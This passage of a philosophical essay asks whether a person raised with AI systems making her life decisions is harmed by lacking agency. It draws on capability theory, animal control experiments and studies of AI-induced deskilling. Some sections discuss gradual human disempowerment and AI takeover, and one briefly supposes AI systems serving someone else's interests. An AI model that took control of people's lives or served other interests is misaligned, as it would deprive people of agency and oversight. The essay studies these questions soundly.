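Raz's argument helps Cleo only if her society offers some other way to prosper. A society can stop requiring people to run their own lives without giving them anything else worth doing. Many valuable activities exist only under the right social conditions. Penner's examples are playing tennis and working as a neuroscientist, neither of which has been possible in every time and place.

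Past societies that gave people little choice often still gave them a useful role. A miller's son had little say in becoming a miller, but he had a trade to master, a recognised place in the village, and neighbours who would go without flour if he did his work badly. Much of what was good about his life came from other people needing his work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI systems could take over nearly everything that institutions need people for. Cleo may work as a botanist, but if the systems are better at botany than she is, her job could be closer to a hobby they have arranged for her.

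Other good things don't depend on people being useful to the economy. People could still love their friends, play tennis and sing in choirs, and they would have more time to do so. A woman can happily sing in a choir for forty years without ever choosing the music. So an AI-run society could still offer people something worthwhile.

We have more reason to doubt that it could offer as much. Being a good friend sometimes means deciding whether to forgive someone or tell him something he doesn't want to hear. If Cleo does these things because a system advised her to, her friends may be getting less from her than they think. Someone also has to choose a choir's music, even though most members don't. People keep a tradition alive partly by arguing over how to change it. If nobody in Cleo's society made such decisions, the systems would have to make them, or the traditions would stop developing.

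Penner argues that Raz's independence condition is important even in societies that don't judge a life by how autonomous it is. People need to be free from interference with their bodies, property and power to make agreements before they can rightfully pursue any kind of good life. Cleo formally has this freedom. But independence also excludes manipulation, and the systems chose what she would care about. If that was manipulation rather than ordinary upbringing, Cleo lacks something she would need in any society.

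### Cultures without an ideal of independence

History might seem to show that people can manage without agency. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the modern ideal of freedom would have made little sense to many past cultures. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the view that individual autonomy is a basic value "very much a modern development" in the Western tradition. If people lived good lives before anyone held that view, perhaps Cleo's generation can do so after everyone has given it up.

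But people can exercise agency without having an ideal of it. The encyclopedia distinguishes *basic autonomy*, which means being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself, from *ideal autonomy*, which means being as authentic and free of manipulation as possible. Most adults have basic autonomy, though perhaps nobody fully achieves the ideal.

A medieval farmer probably never wondered whether he was living authentically, but he still had to decide which neighbour to trust with a loan. Where parents arranged their children's marriages, at least the parents made a very important decision, and the children could expect to do the same for their own children one day.

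Agency doesn't require deciding alone, either. According to the encyclopedia, theorists have increasingly tried to separate autonomy from individualism. A nun who takes a vow of obedience, or a daughter who consults her whole family before she marries, might be directing her own life. Wall would disagree about the nun if her vow left her with too few decisions, because Wall thinks autonomous people must keep making their own decisions, not just choose their way of life once. Wall would disagree about Ben for the same reason. But Cleo isn't autonomous on either view, since she never chose to delegate.

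Many past societies didn't prize individual independence, but it is hard to think of one whose members as a whole lacked agency. The people who came closest to lacking it were those, such as slaves, whose lives others controlled, and nobody offers them as examples of people who flourished without freedom. People can also need something they have no idea of. Sailors, for example, died of scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamin C. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that even if culture largely determines what people want, we can still study how cultural patterns affect their welfare.

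### What the aristocrats lost

Another historical argument is that people can lose power without becoming worse off. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, made it in January 2025 in a comment on a forum post of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. The Industrial Revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence, yet hardly anyone regards this as bad. Barnett's reasons are that most other people gained and that individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, because a growing economy can make everyone richer. He thinks humans could likewise live well while AI systems became more powerful, and that the systems' own interests might count too.

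Arguably, the aristocrats' descendants have no complaint today. A duke's great-great-granddaughter who works as a dentist doesn't suffer from having no tenants to command.

Barnett adapted a comparison that others use as a warning. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that humans would probably lose control of a competitive AI economy even if they owned all the capital at the start, and cites the feudal aristocracy as a precedent. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the disempowerment paper, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned all the land and had all the political connections, but mostly got no share of the new wealth. Kings, who once had absolute power, became figureheads with "very little room to manoeuvre".

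Both sides are mainly discussing power over the economy and the state. To see whether the argument applies to Cleo, we need to separate several kinds of power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three:

- power *over* other people, meaning the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't;
- power *to* act, and especially to build a flourishing life for oneself;
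- influence over how civilisation develops.

The aristocrats lost much of their power over other people and their influence over the country, but they kept the power to direct their own lives, and some of their descendants gained it. The dentist can choose her own husband and profession, which a duke's daughter in 1750 generally couldn't. Their history is therefore good evidence that people can lose power over others without harm, but almost no evidence about whether someone is harmed by never learning to direct herself.

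Barnett's own proposal doesn't go as far as full delegation. It relies on laws to protect individual people's autonomy and property, and Barnett compares humans in such a future to retirees who live comfortably on their savings. But retirees decide how to spend their days, while Cleo would be more like a king whose courtiers planned his whole life, including his opinions, from the day he was born.

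Power over someone needn't take anything away from her. Bales discusses the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and which positions they play. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the power to develop their skills. Cleo's systems have at least as much power over her and also serve her interests. But unlike the players, who become more capable under their coach, Cleo has never become capable of running her own life.

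Barnett's other reason, that the change would benefit others, doesn't bear on whether it harmed Cleo. If AI systems have interests of their own, a society run by them might be better overall, just as society was better overall after the aristocracy declined. Such changes can still harm particular people.

### Absolute and relative poverty

Economists and sociologists have similarly disputed whether poverty means having too little or having less than other people. The dispute began after Seebohm Rowntree's surveys of York showed that, by his standard, working-class poverty in the city had fallen from 31% in 1936 to less than 3% in 1951. The sociologist Peter Townsend thought such standards were out of date. Using a more generous one, he found that as many as one in seven Britons were poor in 1960. He argued that a changing society continually creates new needs, so the necessities of life are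 not fixed, and he therefore rejected the idea of "absolute" need.

If Townsend's argument applied to agency, Cleo's society would have stopped creating a need for it, and she would be no more deprived without it than people in 1850 were without telephones.

Sen (1983) agrees in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, a lecture published as a paper, that Townsend's work was a useful corrective, but thinks poverty has an "absolutist core". Someone who can buy one Cadillac a day isn't poor just because his neighbours can buy two. And if poverty were purely a matter of having less than others, a disaster that hurt everyone equally wouldn't increase it. In the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, starvation was so widespread that comparisons between people revealed little about how bad things were.

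Sen also rejects setting the poverty line at whatever income the state guarantees. A government could then reduce poverty by cutting benefits, because fewer people would fall below the line. He thinks people can be poor even when it isn't feasible to relieve their poverty, since "inescapable poverty is still poverty". Similarly, Cleo's society shouldn't be able to abolish a lack of agency by declaring that people have enough.

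Yet Sen accepts much of what Townsend says about goods. Adam Smith observed that in eighteenth-century England even the poorest respectable person would have been ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. The shoes were necessary only because other people wore them. But Sen argues that people needed them to avoid shame, not merely to be *less ashamed than others*. He concludes that deprivation is absolute when measured by people's capabilities, meaning what they can do and be, but often relative when measured by the goods they need to have those capabilities.

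Someone can therefore have plenty of goods and still be deprived. Peacock calls such people the "affluent poor" and discusses two capabilities that Sen treats as essential to avoiding poverty: appearing in public without shame and taking part in the life of the community. Cleo has both. A grown woman who needed software to tell her whom to sit with at lunch might be embarrassed in Ann's town, but everyone in Cleo's town relies on it for that.

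How Sen's distinction applies to agency depends on whether agency is more like the shoes or more like avoiding shame, which the distinction itself doesn't settle. If agency is a capability, it stays the same from one society to another, while the means of exercising it vary. Ann, for example, needs to be able to read contracts and manage a bank account, while a medieval farmer needed neither. On this view, everybody in Cleo's society is deprived of the capability itself. But if people need agency only to get by, as they needed shoes, then a society that lets them get by without it hasn't deprived them of anything. Wall's example of the woman with no control over her life suggests the first view, and Raz's claim about prospering suggests the second.

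### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum does answer it, by listing the capabilities that everyone should have. In *Women and Human Development* she names ten:

- life of a normal length;
- bodily health;
- bodily integrity, which includes moving about freely and being safe from assault;
- using the senses, imagination and thought;
- emotional attachment to people and things;
- practical reason, which means forming a conception of what is good and reflecting critically on how to plan one's life;
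- living with and for others, with self-respect;
- living in relation to animals, plants and the natural world;
- play;
- control over one's environment, through political participation, property and work.

Cleo lacks something close to practical reason. Nussbaum gives practical reason a special place because she thinks it should shape how people pursue everything else on her list. She also distinguishes abilities people are born ready to develop, abilities they have developed, and abilities they have developed and are free to use. Cleo has only the first kind, so it isn't enough that nobody would stop her from planning her life.

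The list sets a minimum that doesn't depend on what is normal in a society. People needn't direct their lives as fully as Ann does, but a woman whose most independent decision is choosing between jam and marmalade would fall below any plausible minimum. Nussbaum also denies that more of one capability can make up for too little of another. So Cleo's 15 extra points of comfort couldn't compensate for her lack of agency, even if agency were worth only 10.

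Because the list consists of opportunities, someone who can eat may fast, and someone who can plan her life may hand it over to others. Ben is not deprived by this standard, at least while he can still take back control of his affairs. But Nussbaum thinks it is often necessary to require children to do the activity itself, since they won't develop a capability they never use.

On an earlier version of Nussbaum's view, a life without certain capacities would be "too impoverished, to be human at all". McMahan objects that this view, like Hurka's perfectionism, excludes people born with severe cognitive impairments from the human species. It might also imply that a society of people like Cleo contained no human beings, which is absurd. Nussbaum's later list avoids this by setting out what a life needs to be worthy of human dignity. That is easier to accept, but it is a value judgement that people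 who think Cleo is fine won't share.

Other critics say that the list is the outlook of modern Western liberals disguised as a universal standard. Nussbaum replies that each society can interpret the list in its own way, and that people within every culture disagree. Women in traditional societies have often objected to having no say over their lives, so it would be wrong to treat the views of those in charge as the views of the whole culture. This reply is strong for the societies she has in mind but weaker for Cleo's, where there may be no dissenters to point to. But that might be because nobody there has learned to question how they live, in which case their agreement wouldn't be worth much.

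Sen has always declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities. He prefers to let people decide through public discussion which ones matter and how much. Cleo's contemporaries might well leave out planning one's own life. But to decide this themselves, rather than let the systems decide for them, they would have to work out what they thought a good life required, which would take some practical reason.

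## What growing up without control does to animals and children

If Cleo's upbringing had made her fearful or helpless, everyone could agree that it was bad for her, without appealing to a list of capabilities. A hedonist would count the fear itself, and a desire theorist would count her desire to be rid of it. The example stipulates that she is content, but a real child raised under full delegation might not be. Psychologists can't raise children without control over their surroundings to find out, but they have raised monkeys and rats that way.

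### The yoked design

An animal with no control over its food may also get less of it, so comparing it with an animal that has control wouldn't show which difference mattered. The *yoked* design avoids this problem by giving two animals the same treats at the same times while letting only one of them control the supply. The animals live in identical cages, each with a lever. When the first animal, called the master, presses its lever, both get a treat, but the yoked animal's lever isn't connected to anything.

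Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, define control by comparing two probabilities. An animal has control over an outcome if, for at least one thing it can do,

P(outcome | it acts) ≠ P(outcome | it doesn't act).

Suppose the master gets a treat in 90% of the minutes when it presses its lever, and never otherwise. The yoked animal might get one in 20% of minutes, whether or not it presses its own lever. It can get as many treats as the master, and pressing will sometimes seem to work. To find out that it has no control, it has to learn what happens when it doesn't press.

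### Infant monkeys

For *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) raised 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four. Two master groups had devices that delivered food, water and treats. Two yoked groups had the same devices, but theirs didn't work. They received a reward whenever a master monkey earned one. The fifth group lived in a standard laboratory cage, without the devices or the variety of treats. The monkeys entered these cages in their second month, and testing began in the second half of their first year.

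The master monkeys were less afraid of a mechanical toy robot than the yoked monkeys, and they explored an unfamiliar playroom more. Master and yoked monkeys reacted alike when the experimenters separated them from their companions, except that the masters seemed to cope better when the monkeys could actively do something about their situation.

On most measures the yoked monkeys did no worse than those in the standard cage. Mineka and colleagues conclude that having control helped the masters, rather than that a prolonged lack of control harmed the yoked monkeys. This conclusion favors the view that Cleo is fine, because it suggests that she missed a benefit rather than that she is in a bad condition.

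But the monkeys in the standard cage had little control either. Perhaps they and the yoked monkeys were both badly off, and only the masters were developing normally. An infant monkey in a forest affects what it eats and who comes near it all day long, so the masters' cage may have been the closest to ordinary life. The experiment shows that control made a difference, but we can't say whether the yoked monkeys were badly off until we decide what to compare them with. There were also only two groups of each kind, and monkeys that live together influence one another, so one unusually bold group could have affected the results a good deal.

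A smaller experiment supports the finding but narrows it. In *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006) gave 12 infant monkeys food treats for 12 weeks, either for pressing a lever or on the yoked schedule. At five months the infants went into a new environment, sometimes in a group and sometimes alone. The masters were more active there and had a smaller response in the stress hormone cortisol, but only when they were alone. Before that, the two groups had the same baseline cortisol.

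So a lack of control could leave an animal vulnerable without making it unhappy at home. Cleo, too, might be calm in her flat, or in a new place with friends, but panic the first time she had to face something unfamiliar alone. Her contentment would be genuine, but it would depend on the systems keeping her out of such situations. If they always did, she would never feel that fear, so a hedonist could not count it as a harm.

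### Rats

The best-known study of rats raised without control is *Control of Their Environment Reduces Emotionality in Rats* (1973), by Justin Joffe, Richard Rawson and James Mulick. Some of the rats could press levers to get food and water and to change the lighting. Others got the same food, water and lighting at the same times, but couldn't control them. The experimenters then put the rats in an open arena, which frightens rats because it has nowhere to hide. The rats that had grown up with control explored more and defecated less, a standard sign that rats are less afraid.

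*Emotionality and Intelligence in the Hooded Rat*, a less-known master's thesis from the University of Cape Town (Vasiljkovich, 1971), found mixed results. Vasiljkovich raised 24 male rats from weaning in four sets of six. In each set, three rats could press levers for food and water and three were yoked to them. The sets stayed in these cages for 20, 30, 40 or 50 days, and then every rat spent four minutes a day in an open arena for six days. The rats with control were calmer than the yoked rats after 20 and 50 days, but there was no difference after 30 days, and the yoked rats were calmer after 40. Neither group was better at solving mazes. The rats with control weighed more when they left the cages, but the difference was gone by the next weighing.

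Vasiljkovich suggests that new cages without familiar smells may have spoiled the 30-day result, and that building noise may have spoiled the 40-day one. These explanations may be right, but they came after the results, and with only three rats in each group, a single nervous animal can change the outcome. The early research therefore gives some reason to think control makes young animals less fearful, but not enough to say how large or reliable the effect is.

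### Where Cleo differs from a yoked monkey

Even a large and reliable effect might not carry over to Cleo. Being yoked may be bad partly because things come at the wrong time, since a yoked monkey gets a drink when another monkey is thirsty. Cleo's systems respond to her own needs, so her dinner arrives when she is hungry.

They also come without warning. *The Origins of Neuroticism* (Barlow and colleagues, 2014) describes a study of infant monkeys whose mothers had to search for food. The infants had higher levels of a stress hormone if their mothers' food supply was unpredictable than if it was always plentiful or always scarce. An animal that controls its food can also predict when it will come. Cleo doesn't control her meals but can predict them very well, so she may avoid whatever harm unpredictability does.

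The monkeys were unusual too, because they grew up without their mothers. Brunelli, Blake and colleagues note in *Effects of a Mechanical Response-Contingent Surrogate on the Development of Behaviors* that nursery-raised infants differ in behaviour and physiology from those raised by their mothers. Young macaques kept in pairs cling to each other and don't break their partner's hold, so they have less opportunity to explore. A working lever may matter more to such an infant than to one whose mother responds whenever it cries.

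The most important difference is that control, as these experiments define it, is narrower than agency. The master monkeys could make treats appear, but they formed no plans for their lives. Cleo has a fair amount of this kind of control. She gets marmalade when she asks for it, and when she hits a tennis ball, it goes over the net. But she has no part in deciding what her life is for, and neither did any monkey in these experiments. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (2023), a review, points out that most research on control has studied only the ability to start or stop something pleasant or unpleasant, not choice as such.

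A designer of full delegation who had read these studies could fill Cleo's nursery with buttons and musical toys. If the findings apply to children, these might make her as bold as a master monkey, but she would still grow up without agency. The experiments are therefore a better guide to what would happen to a child if her systems didn't respond to her than if they responded to everything except her attempts to run her own life.

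### Learned helplessness

The yoked design became famous through experiments on unpleasant events. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to two groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could stop each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second, yoked group got the same shocks as a partner in the first, and its shocks stopped only when the partner pressed the panel. A third group got no shocks. Later, all the dogs could escape shocks by jumping a small hurdle. The yoked dogs failed to learn this, while the other two groups learned it well.

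Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had stopped trying because they had learned that nothing they did mattered. This became known as *learned helplessness*. As Baratta and colleagues recall, the theory also predicted that animals given food regardless of what they did would later have trouble learning to obtain it. That prediction would apply to Cleo, who has been given good things all her life without having to arrange them. On the original theory, a comfortable upbringing without control should teach passivity, just as uncontrollable shocks do.

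But Maier and Seligman (2016) have since reversed their theory, writing in *Learned helplessness at fifty* that it "got it backward". Passivity is the unlearned, default response to prolonged bad events. Animals learn instead that they *can* control such events, and this learning overcomes the passivity.

The reversal came from research on rats' brains. A long series of shocks strongly activates serotonin-releasing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, an area of the brainstem, and this serotonin heightens fear and inhibits escape. If a rat can stop the shocks by turning a wheel, circuits in its prefrontal cortex respond to the link between turning the wheel and the shock ending, and they inhibit the brainstem cells. If the rat has no control over the shocks, this inhibition doesn't happen.

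Baratta and colleagues describe two experiments that support this account. In one, experimenters switched off part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could stop the shocks. The rats turned the wheel as well as ever, but afterwards they were as passive and fearful as rats that had had no control. In the other, they activated the same region in rats that couldn't stop the shocks, and these rats later escaped normally. So the protection came from activity in this region, which control usually produces.

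If Maier and Seligman's revised theory is right and passivity comes from prolonged adversity, there is less reason to expect Cleo to be helpless, because she has had hardly any adversity. The revision also fits the 1986 monkey study, in which the yoked monkeys were much like those in the standard cage and the masters differed from both groups.

However, Cleo may have missed some protection. Rats that learned to stop shocks at 35 days old were still protected as adults, 56 days later, against the effects of shocks they couldn't stop. The protection also extends to other kinds of trouble. Rats that had been able to stop shocks a week earlier didn't develop the usual problems after another rat defeated them, even though the two events took place on different floors and with different experimenters. If people are similar, Ann's early setbacks may have given her preparation that Cleo lacks for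 later ones she can do nothing about, such as a bereavement.

This protection seems to require adversity as well as control. When experimenters activated the rats' prefrontal cortex without any shocks, the rats gained no protection against later ones. Baratta and colleagues suggest that a person who experiences only positive events may be impossible to immunise against adversity. That could be true of Cleo, but equally of a lucky child who made all her own decisions and never had one turn out badly. If so, part of the problem with Cleo's childhood was a lack of adversity rather than a lack of control.

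There are three reasons not to rely heavily on these findings. The passivity that follows uncontrollable shocks lasts only two or three days in rats, so it is a poor model of a lifelong condition. Control also doesn't prevent every effect of shock, since stress hormones rise just as much in rats that can stop the shock as in rats that can't. And most of the experiments used males. Female rats learn to turn the wheel equally well, but this doesn't protect them, apparently because they learn it as a habit, without keeping track of what the action achieves. Control did protect them when a drug made them rely less on habit. Baratta and colleagues say that nobody knows whether men and women differ in a similar way.

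### Children with little control

Children whose parents control them closely tend to be more anxious. Barlow and colleagues review research linking intrusive parenting to a weaker sense of control, and a weak sense of control to *neuroticism*, the tendency to have frequent, intense negative emotions and feel unable to cope. In one study that followed children over time, those whose mothers had been unresponsive to them as babies reported less control over their surroundings at age eleven.

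Intrusive parents may make children anxious, but anxious children may also lead their parents to step in more often, and parents pass on their genes as well as their habits. Barlow and colleagues say they can't conclusively separate cause from effect. They attribute 40% to 60% of the differences in neuroticism to genes, and report that in twin studies the environment siblings share predicts almost none of them. If ordinary differences between homes matter so little, an overcautious mother probably has only a small effect. But no family in those studies raised a child like Cleo, and a factor that matters little within the usual range can matter a great deal outside it, as food does for height when children don't get enough to eat.

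A change that affects nearly all children at once won't show up in comparisons between families. In *Decline in Independent Activity as a Cause of Decline in Children's Mental Well-being* (2023), Peter Gray, David Lancy and David Bjorklund argue that one such change is a major cause of rising anxiety and depression among young people. Children, they say, have lost much of their freedom to play, roam and do things without an adult in charge. In England, 86% of primary school children were allowed to travel home from school alone in 1971, but only 25% in 2010.

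Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund think having less independent activity harms children in two ways. Independent activity is enjoyable, so children who get less of it are immediately less happy. It also teaches them that they can solve problems, so children who get less of it are less able to cope later. Of these two harms, only the loss of enjoyment would be hard to find in Cleo, who has plenty of other things to enjoy.

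*Neighborhood Social Processes and Adolescents' Depressive Symptoms* (2025) offers some support for the argument about coping. Adolescents who felt more capable of getting around their neighbourhoods later reported fewer symptoms of depression. The later symptoms can't have caused the earlier feeling, but a child's temperament or a safer street could explain both.

Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund also rely on evidence that young people came to feel less in control of their lives. Psychologists measure this with questionnaires about *locus of control*, which is internal if people think that what happens to them depends mostly on what they do, and external if they think it depends mostly on luck or other people. In *It's Beyond My Control* (2004), Jean Twenge, Liqing Zhang and Charles Im combined many such surveys, covering more than 18,000 American college students and 6,500 children between 1960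 and 2002. Both groups became more external, and the average college student in 2002 had a more external score than 80% of college students in the early 1960s.

Twenge, Zhang and Im offered an explanation other than lost playtime. They thought Americans had become more cynical and individualistic, and more inclined to blame outside forces when things went wrong. The change may also have been smaller than it looked. *Rethinking "Generation Me"* (2010), by Kali Trzesniewski and Brent Donnellan, examined surveys of 477,380 American high-school seniors from 1976 to 2006 and found little meaningful change in locus of control. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because part of the rise in the earlier study took place before 1976, and the seniors answered only a few questions on the subject. But the high-school surveys covered a broader range of young people than the surveys of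 college students, so it is uncertain how much belief in control fell after the mid-1970s, when English children's freedom to travel alone was shrinking fastest.

Researchers have also blamed the rise in anxiety and depression on smartphones, social media and pressure at school, and young people may be more willing than earlier generations to report symptoms. The timing is a problem for Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund's explanation, because depression among American teenagers rose most sharply after about 2012, decades after children began to lose their freedom. The effects could have built up slowly, but an explanation that allows for any delay is difficult to test.

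International comparisons are inconclusive. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* (2026) compared changes in the qualities adults want to instil in children with changes in anxiety disorders across 70 countries and three decades. Overall, changes in how much people valued independence weren't related to changes in anxiety. In Western, industrialised countries, an emphasis on independence had worse effects than elsewhere, and the strongest predictor of anxiety was a change in the importance of religious faith. However, the study measured what adults wanted for children, which may have little to do with what they let children do, since parents who value independence can still, for example, drive a fourteen-year-old to school.

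Even if Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund are right, part of the anxiety they describe may come from children knowing that they will have to run their own lives at eighteen or so and aren't ready. Nobody will ever expect Cleo to run hers. The evidence about today's children therefore gives much more reason to worry about children who are denied control and then suddenly expected to take it than about people who are never expected to. The first generation raised under full delegation could face that sudden change if the arrangement failed.

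### Learning with AI from the start

Studies of AI users are more relevant to how Cleo came to lack the ability to direct her life. In an essay on how AI may change people by 2035, the philosopher Charles Ess (2025) distinguishes *deskilling*, the loss of abilities people already have, from *no-skilling*, the removal of the opportunities they would need to acquire those abilities. Ben is at risk of deskilling, and Cleo is a case of no-skilling.

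Ess is most concerned about practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*: the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation and to correct that judgement when it goes wrong. Ess thinks that people develop it only by practising, as they learn an instrument, and that handing judgements over to AI takes the practice away. Ess compares the worst outcome to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people don't suffer from being unfree because they have forgotten what autonomy was, or never learned. Ess assumes that this would be bad for them because practical wisdom is central to a good life. This is a version of the perfectionist's claim, and a defender of Cleo's upbringing would reject it.

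Medical teachers have a similar worry about trainees, which they call *never-skilling*. Raja-Elie Abdulnour, Brian Gin and Christy Boscardin discuss it in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), along with deskilling and "mis-skilling", or picking up an AI system's errors. A student who always sees the AI's diagnosis before forming her own may qualify without learning to diagnose. The best-known evidence from medicine is about deskilling. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI. In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. Like Ben, these doctors had learned the skill before they had any help.

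To study never-skilling, researchers have to start with people who don't yet have a skill, let some of them learn it with AI, and then take the AI away. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of simply supplying answers, and some with only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those with books, and students with the hints scored 127% higher. When all of them then sat an exam without AI, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used books, while those who had received hints did about as well as the students with books.

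The students who had learned less didn't realise it, which suggests that people who haven't acquired an ability may be poor judges of whether they have it. This is a small, measurable version of the problem with Cleo's contentment, though it doesn't show that such people would also be poor judges of whether they need the ability.

Adults learning something new can fall behind in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Half of them could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, that half averaged 50%, while the other half averaged 67%. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

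Both trials suggest that how people use an AI affects what they learn more than whether they use one, so Cleo's condition looks avoidable. Her systems could have asked what she thought before offering a suggestion, or let her carry out a bad plan and then talked it over with her. That might have taught her to make decisions as effectively as Ann's parents taught Ann.

However, these trials were short and covered narrow skills. The participants already had years of practice running their own lives, and the researchers chose what they would learn. Nobody has tested whether a child who gets advice on every friendship and purchase fails to learn how to make those decisions. It seems likely, since deciding improves with practice, as mathematics does, but a child might also learn a lot by watching others decide well.

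An exam without AI also measures what people can do after losing their help. The result matters a great deal to a doctor's patients, because a doctor who never learned to read scans won't catch the AI's mistakes. It matters less if the help is reliable and permanent, as the medieval king's clerks were.

In the example, Cleo's systems are competent and stay that way, but real parents couldn't be sure of that. If the systems began to choose badly for her, or to serve somebody else's interests, she would find it hard to notice or to take over. A hedonist would count that risk against her upbringing even if nothing ever went wrong, just as a parent who drives a child around without a seat belt treats the child badly even if they never crash. But a risk of harm isn't the same as harm, and good enough safeguards could make the risk very small.

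### If the effects could be treated

The animal experiments suggest that someone raised without control might be more timid in new places and less resilient when things go wrong. If children like Cleo did turn out this way, their society could give them more control, but it might also be able to treat the timidity directly.

In rats, a single dose of the anaesthetic ketamine prevented the usual effects of uncontrollable shock a month later, and Baratta and colleagues think that it acts on the same pathway as control. Researchers are still investigating whether it could protect people in advance. The experiments measure harm as fear and passivity, so if such a drug made Cleo as brave and resilient as Ann, they would provide no further reason to think that her upbringing was bad for her, even though she would have no more agency than before. Anyone who thinks that lacking agency is bad in itself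 needs a reason that would still apply after the treatment had worked.

Later experience may also undo some of the damage. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (2021), people who had repeatedly heard an unpleasant sound they couldn't prevent made less effort to avoid a new one. Once they had control in another situation, they began trying again. Cleo might need much longer, because these people had grown up with ordinary control over their lives and were recovering something Cleo never had.

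If psychologists raised a thousand children like Cleo and found them all calm, active and resilient, the results would refute only the prediction that such children must suffer because of their upbringing, and wouldn't prove that Cleo is fine.

A possible treatment is little comfort to parents deciding now, since nobody has tried one on a child who grew up this way. Letting a child make some decisions and live with the results is easy by comparison, and it would also teach her something she could use if the systems failed.
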